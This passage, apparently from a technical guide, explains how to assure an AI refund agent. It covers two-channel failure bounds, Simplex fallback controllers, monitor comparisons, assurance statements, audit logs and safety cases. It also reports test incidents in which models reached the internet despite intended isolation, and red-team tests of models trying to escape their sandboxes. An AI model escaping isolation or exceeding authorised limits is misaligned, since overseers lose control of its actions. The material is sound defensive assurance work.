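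Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let $p_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; p_A \times p_B$$

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect depends only on its design and is the same for every demand. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, learning whether B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply. The argument doesn't work for two channels that both fail occasionally, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard and that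 the other may fail too.

The bound has demanding conditions. Someone must have good reasons to believe that B is perfect, such as a simple design, a machine-checked proof and tests without a single failure. "Perfect" means that B never violates the safety requirements that matter, so a valid proof about the wrong specification doesn't count. In practice nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and a common doubt, such as whether the designers understood the requirements, can affect both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for all such common causes:

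$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates when there is no common cause. In their example, $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $P_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $P_B$ is $10^{-2}$, which gives a bound of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Half of this comes from $C$. Making B ten times less likely to have a fault, so that $P_B$ is $10^{-3}$, would lower the bound only to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Beyond a certain point, the shop gains more from checking its requirements than from further proofs.

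Assessors can also state how confident they are in each number. They then multiply the claimed bounds and add their doubts, as Littlewood and Rushby describe. If they are 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

For the refund cap, the agent is channel A and the policy engine is channel B. If the agent tries to exceed the cap in one conversation in 1,000, and the other numbers are the same as in the example, the bound is 0.2 excessive refunds a day. Most likely the engine is perfect and there will never be any excessive refunds, so the shop shouldn't expect one every five days. But there is a 1 per cent chance that the engine has a fault, which in the worst case would let through all ten attempts every day.

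Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to a monitor that watches a working system, which is closer to the shop's arrangement. They add a term for failures in anything the monitor and the system share. In the shop, that includes the order database, since the agent and the engine would both use the same wrong price. They also account for the harm caused by unnecessary interventions. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled so fast that a monitor treated the readings as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, but the specification wrongly classed any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible. A wrongly blocked refund usually causes only a delay, so the shop can accept more mistakes of this kind.

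An anomaly detector can't serve as channel B because it has a known miss rate, which makes it certainly imperfect and $p_B$ equal to 1. The bound applies to the caps, but the shop has no possibly perfect check for whether a refund is justified.

### Handing control to something simpler

A policy engine can only block an action, but sometimes stopping is dangerous. An aircraft's flight software, for example, can't reject a bad command and then do nothing. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), adds a simple verified controller that takes over when the complex one might cause harm. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

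Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely:

1. Let the fast program rearrange the items in the list, but not add, delete or change any.
2. When it finishes, check that the list is in order, which takes one pass.
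3. If the list is not in order, or the program takes too long, run the slow program instead.

The result is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program. Sha notes that a person could do the sorting in its place.

For an aircraft, nobody may be able to check whether a command is the right one. Simplex asks instead whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. If the complex controller proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the system executes it only if

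$$\mathrm{do}(s,a) \in R$$

Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The system starts in $R$ and no permitted step leaves it, so it stays there, by the same induction that proved the refund cap. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

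Sha says engineers must verify three things: that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design is supposed to tolerate. The simple part doesn't need to do everything the complex part does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes ambitious actions but can carry them out only under supervision.

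The shop's simple controller could be a fixed script that looks up the order, pays small refunds that meet a few exact conditions, and passes every other case to staff. If refunds are due within five days and staff need a day to process one, the script must take over unresolved cases by the end of the fourth day. The agent must also leave part of the daily cap for the script's refunds, so the shop could stop the agent at 18,000 dollars and keep the last 2,000 for the script. Simplex therefore helps the shop meet the refund deadline, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking actions, but the shop still needs enough staff to handle the cases the script passes on.

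Other parts of the agent's work are harder to fit into this scheme. Physics determines which states an aircraft can recover from, but no comparable equations exist for a conversation. If the agent has emailed a customer promising a refund they aren't owed, no script can unsend the email. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language model agents as an open question. GURU attempts this for engineering and operations software. Its learned agents are the complex part, validated solvers and similar algorithms are the simple part, and a rules engine decides between them.

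All these designs are meant to let a developer replace the complex part without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), an early draft, argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which this is possible, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. For the shop, it is possible at most for the caps. A new language model would leave the proof of the caps intact, but its rate of unjustified refunds could be quite different.

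### Evidence from direct comparisons

Few studies compare rules, statistical checks and their combination on the same tasks. Yang compared all three on two sets of proposed agent actions, such as shell commands and network requests. The rule-based check used 170 rules, and the statistical check used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. In the combined version, the judge reviewed every action the rules had not blocked.

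| Check | Missed, 300 actions | False alarms, 300 actions | Missed, 630 actions | False alarms, 630 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Judge | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The combination missed far fewer dangerous actions than either check alone, but its false alarm rate was almost the sum of the two separate rates. Its overall accuracy on the smaller set was 88.0 per cent, compared with 95.0 for the rules. Which system is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In a pilot test, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules returned a warning or a request for review. This kept about 80 per cent of the reduction in misses, with about 30 per cent of the extra false alarms.

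These results don't establish whether the two checks fail independently. The percentages imply that the combination missed about one dangerous action in each set. If the checks failed independently, the expected number of joint misses across both sets would be about 0.5, so two could easily be chance. Yang also wrote the smaller test set and added rules after seeing what the system missed on the larger one, which probably makes the rules look more effective than they would be on new actions.

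Hossain and colleagues found that adding a learned score to the rules barely improved detection. On their 128 plans, the rules had an F1 score of 0.949 with or without the learned score, which reached 0.549 alone. On R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, the full system scored 0.861 and the rules alone scored 0.849. A difference that small could be chance. The researchers also report that one new rule had raised the full system's score from 0.848 to 0.861, so the learned score may have contributed nothing there. The contrast with Yang's results makes sense because Yang's judge could interpret the action itself, while NEXUS's learned score used nine simple features of the plan, such as its length and the number of steps of each type.

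Both studies scored individual actions, plans or recorded runs, so neither shows how many customers would get a correct refund or how much money a shop would save. The wider evidence is also weak. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies. The shop can get more relevant evidence by running a new detector for a month and recording its verdicts without letting them affect refunds. Reviewers can then check the conversations it flagged and a random sample of the others to find out what it would have caught that the rules missed, and how many honest customers it would have delayed.

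## Stating the guarantee and keeping it true

Once the checks are running, the shop's owner or an auditor will want to know what they guarantee. A useful answer is specific enough that someone could find out if it were wrong. It also lists the events that would invalidate the guarantee, because proofs and estimates both depend on facts that can change.

### A template for assurance statements

An assurance statement describes one property and the evidence for it. The table shows statements for two refund requirements, one that the shop has proved and one that it has estimated.

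| Entry | Refund cap | Unjustified refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No customer account receives more than 200 dollars in refunds in one calendar day | Fewer than 0.1% of conversations end in an unjustified refund |
| Scope | All refunds under version 4.2 of the policy engine, whatever the language model proposes | Conversations in November, with the language model, prompt and tools in use that month |
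| Assumptions | The payment system accepts refund requests only from the engine; the rest of the trusted base works correctly | The sample is random and covers all conversations; conversations fail independently |
| Type of evidence | A solver's proof that the rules imply the cap, and a machine-checked proof that the engine's code obeys the rules | Review of 6,000 conversations, which found one unjustified refund, and a test of the reviewers on 50 known cases |
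| Numerical bound | No violation in any run of the formal model | Below 0.1%, with at least 90% confidence |
| Voided by | A change to the engine, rules, tools or payment credentials; a refund in the ledger that the engine did not approve | A new language model, prompt, tool or refund policy; a different mix of customers; a drift alarm |

The property refers to accounts and calendar days because those are what the engine counts. It would not hold if it referred to people or to any 24-hour period. A person with two accounts can receive 400 dollars in a day without breaking this cap, and a person with one account can receive 200 dollars just before midnight and 200 just after.

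The bound on unjustified refunds allows for reviewers' mistakes. Finding one unjustified refund in 6,000 conversations gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 4.74/6,000, or 0.079 per cent, if reviewers recognise every such refund. To check how many they recognise, the shop mixes 50 old conversations with known unjustified refunds into their work, and they recognise 45. With 95 per cent confidence, they recognise at least 80 per cent of such cases, so the bound rises to 0.079/0.80, or 0.099 per cent. Each calculation has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the final bound is at least 90 per cent. The true rate could still be higher if the 50 known cases were easier to recognise than most.

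Metere also states the assumptions behind his proof that an agent's skills stay within their declared capabilities. He treats the language model as an adversary that may propose anything. He assumes that the software intercepts every tool call, that the log correctly records every executed effect, and that the same call under the same policy always gets the same verdict. He notes that the proof doesn't cover the possibility that the model refuses to act, and the refund cap doesn't cover it either.

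"The agent is formally verified" omits all six entries in the template. A customer could take it to mean that the agent never makes a mistake, although nobody has verified the language model. The shop could write this instead:

> A machine-checked proof shows that version 4.2 of our policy engine never approves more than 200 dollars in refunds to one account in one calendar day, whatever the language model proposes. The proof assumes that no refund can bypass the engine, and we test that assumption every day. The proof does not cover whether refunds are justified. We estimate from a review of 6,000 conversations in November that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ended in an unjustified refund.

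Claims about detectors need the same treatment. "Our monitor catches 96 per cent of anomalies" means little unless the reader also knows the kind of anomaly, the source of the test conversations and the false alarm rate.

### What each change voids

The proof of the cap covers every action a language model could propose, so it still holds when the model changes. The failure rate and the anomaly baseline describe how one agent behaved with one group of customers, so the shop has to measure them again when either changes.

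| Change | Proof of the cap | Failure rate | Anomaly baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | Holds | Estimate again | Rebuild |
| Different mix of customers | Holds | Estimate again, or reweight the rates for each kind of conversation | Recalibrate, unless each kind has its own threshold |
| New tool | Check every route to a payment again | Estimate again | Rebuild |
| New version of the policy engine | Prove again | Estimate again if verdicts or messages change | Rebuild if verdicts or messages change |
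| New payment provider | Test the assumptions again | Holds if the agent gets the same results | Holds if the agent gets the same results |
| New definition of a justified refund | Holds | Review the sample again | Recheck the accepted conversations |

A theorem can stay true but become irrelevant when the agent gets a new tool. If the shop lets the agent issue store credit, for example, the engine still limits refunds to 200 dollars, but a customer could receive 200 dollars in cash and another 500 in credit. A new version of the engine can also change the failure rate, because the agent reads the reason for each block and may respond differently to a different message.

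Re-establishing an estimate usually takes much longer than rechecking a proof. Dafny checked each path through the PocketFlow agent in less than three seconds, though an engineer may have to repair a proof after the code changes. Reviewing another 6,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 200 hours, so the shop has a reason to combine several prompt changes into one release. If it rents its language model, it should also request a fixed version and record that version in every trace. Otherwise the provider could replace the model without the shop knowing that its estimate no longer applied.

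The proved cap makes it safer to collect the new evidence. Suppose the shop gives a new version of the agent 10 per cent of its conversations, or 1,000 a day, and limits that version's total refunds to 2,000 dollars a day. After six days, reviewers have 6,000 conversations to judge. Even if the new version approves every request, the shop can lose at most 12,000 dollars during the trial. Choosing the conversations at random keeps the trial representative of that week's customers.

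The system should respond automatically when the assurance statement becomes void, because people forget to update documents. In Metere's design, the software rechecks a skill's proof each time it starts. It also labels each skill as unverified, declared, tested or formal, and a person must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. The shop could store the assurance statement with a cryptographic fingerprint of the engine's code, its rules and the list of tools. If the running system's fingerprint differs, staff would have to approve each refund until someone repeats the proof.

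### A false assumption about isolation

An assumption can also be false from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the environment was supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

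All four tests came from the same outside partner, so different models and tests depended on that partner's configuration. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models. Until then, nobody had noticed that the assumption was false in that test.

Anthropic first searched for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests where the model had access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because a language model can miss cases, the result is strong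 evidence, but not proof, that no others as severe exist.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier explanation. In July, it had reported that the models seemed to believe everything they could reach was simulated, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. For the same reason, the shop should look for the result of the identity check in the log rather than accept "I have checked the customer's identity" in a transcript as evidence that the agent did so.

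Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The sentence in the prompts about internet access described the intended configuration but could not block a connection. A short program that tried to reach an outside address from inside the environment could have exposed the mistake before the tests began.

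### Testing the assumptions

The shop should start by auditing the live configuration, which may differ from the design documents. To check the assumption that no refund bypasses the engine, it can ask the payment provider for a list of every credential that can issue refunds, which should contain only the engine's. An old credential from a discontinued program would make the assumption false even if nobody had used it for years. A script can repeat this check daily and also verify the database settings that prevent two refunds from updating the same total at once.

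Planted violations test whether the controls work in practice. Using a test account whose payments return to the shop, an engineer can try the following each day:

1. Propose a refund of 201 dollars. The engine should block it.
2. Propose two refunds of 150 dollars at the same moment. The engine should allow only one.
3. Send a refund request straight to the payment system from the agent's server. The payment system should reject it.

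Each attempt should also leave a log entry, and the third should alert a person. If any attempt succeeds, the statement about the cap is void. If they all fail, these controls worked on that occasion, but there may be other routes that nobody tried. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a more demanding version of these tests at OpenAI, in which teams of models try to escape their isolated environments or reach the internet.

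The shop can test its anomaly detector the same way, using conversations staff have written to resemble known problems. If the detector flags all 20 in a batch, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of conversations like them. Staff should exclude these conversations from the baseline and the failure estimate. The employees who handle alarms shouldn't know which conversations are planted, because the test should also measure whether they respond and how quickly.

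Incomplete logs can undermine both kinds of statement. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations crash and leave no trace. These 100 conversations a day can never enter the random sample. If all of them ended in an unjustified refund, the true failure rate would be over 1 per cent, even though reviewers had correctly bounded the rate among recorded conversations at 0.1 per cent. The shop can detect missing traces by comparing the number of conversations in its chat system with the number in its log.

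It also needs to know that nobody has changed the records. A hash chain helps with this. Each record $r_n$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous record's fingerprint:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

where $H$ is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who has kept a copy of a recent one can detect the edit. The chain can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. For that, Metere requires the effects observed in the outside world to match the approved and executed actions in the log one to one. Comparing totals is not enough, since one missing refund and one duplicate of the same size would cancel out. The shop therefore has to match each refund with the payment ledger, and each email with the email provider's records.

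### Safety cases

A set of true assurance statements may still leave out something important, so someone has to argue that the listed properties are enough. For example, the shop could prove that refunds never exceed the cap, bound its rate of unjustified refunds and send email only to account holders, while its agent gave customers dangerous advice about repairing a broken lamp.

Such an argument is called a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes it as a report that gives an organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use such reports widely. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be defensible, so whoever makes it must be able to answer a critic.

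A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the shop, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to handle refunds for household goods. One supporting claim would be that the shop can afford the worst losses, and the evidence for it would be the caps and the tests checking that no refund bypasses them. Other claims would cover private data, harmful advice and customers who don't get the money they are owed. The case must also include an argument that this list is complete. If the shop starts selling medicines, the evidence about refunds may still be valid, but the argument about harmful advice no longer applies.

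OpenAI has begun to apply this idea to developing its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

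*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, 2026) describes the procedure. A colleague of the people who wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must immediately begin its plan for pausing all the affected runs. This rule serves the same purpose as the "voided by" entry in the template.

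OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. Each stage needs different evidence. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. Once employees use the model with access to the internet and company systems, an argument based on isolation no longer holds, and the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on classifiers that block dangerous requests.

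Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to decide how fast AI companies may proceed. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Companies are under pressure to continue, so he expects reviewers to accept weak arguments and approve dangerous projects. He adds that safety cases come too late if they only block deployment, since someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

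The complaint about timing applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which also cover training. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, and OpenAI partly concedes it by calling rigorous safety cases an aspiration. A dissenting report may expose mistakes, but its author works for the same company as the people who want the run to continue. The refund agent is an easier case, because the shop can prove a limit on its losses and measure most of the remaining risks. The shop's managers may still want to launch before the evidence is ready, which is a good reason to set the required bounds before anyone sees the results.

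### How strong the published evidence is

Numbers borrowed from published research may be weak support for a safety case. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated the evidence for their nine principal claims using GRADE, a system from medical research that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Seven claims were rated very low and two moderate. A very low rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures, not that the claim is false.

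Most of the key claims come from single studies in narrow settings, such as one simulated household or one customer service benchmark. The studies use such different benchmarks that their results are hard to combine. None of the evaluations was randomised, but this is a less serious weakness than the small number of studies. Randomisation probably matters less here than in medicine, because researchers can run the same task with and without a safeguard, which they can't do with a patient's illness.

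Dantas and colleagues also rated the risk of bias as low for 6 studies, moderate for 14 and high for 12, while the other 6 made no empirical claim to rate. The six low-risk studies were large benchmark papers, which mostly measure how agents behave rather than how well a particular safeguard works. Three problems affect the whole field: language models may have seen the test tasks during training, most tests use fixed or simulated tasks, and researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

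The survey also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and the team did not keep the individual selection records. When three authors repeated the searches in September 2026, they agreed unanimously on 32 of 37 results, so they applied the criteria fairly consistently. But the new searches found only 13 of the original 38 studies. They also found 11 studies, including AgentGuard, that the survey had missed and all three authors would have included. A more complete collection could change some of the ratings.

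These ratings apply to measurements, not theorems. Repeating the Agent-C experiments could show whether agents really complete more tasks with Agent-C than without it, but it would not make the proof of compliance more certain.

An independent team should first repeat the original experiment on the same tasks to check whether the result came from chance or a coding error. The team should then try current language models, other kinds of work, and new tasks that no model could have seen in training. It should publish the complete traces so that others can regrade them. In the verifier tax study, such details showed that the verifier and the grading script applied different rules. Announcing the analysis in advance and publishing the result whatever it is would reduce the bias towards positive findings.

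It would also need many more tasks. Suppose a safeguard raises the safe success rate from 65 to 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 1,400 separate tasks with the safeguard and 1,400 without it. They need fewer if they use the same tasks in both conditions and the results are correlated. The airline and retail parts of τ-bench together have only 165 tasks, and repeating them would not make up the shortfall.
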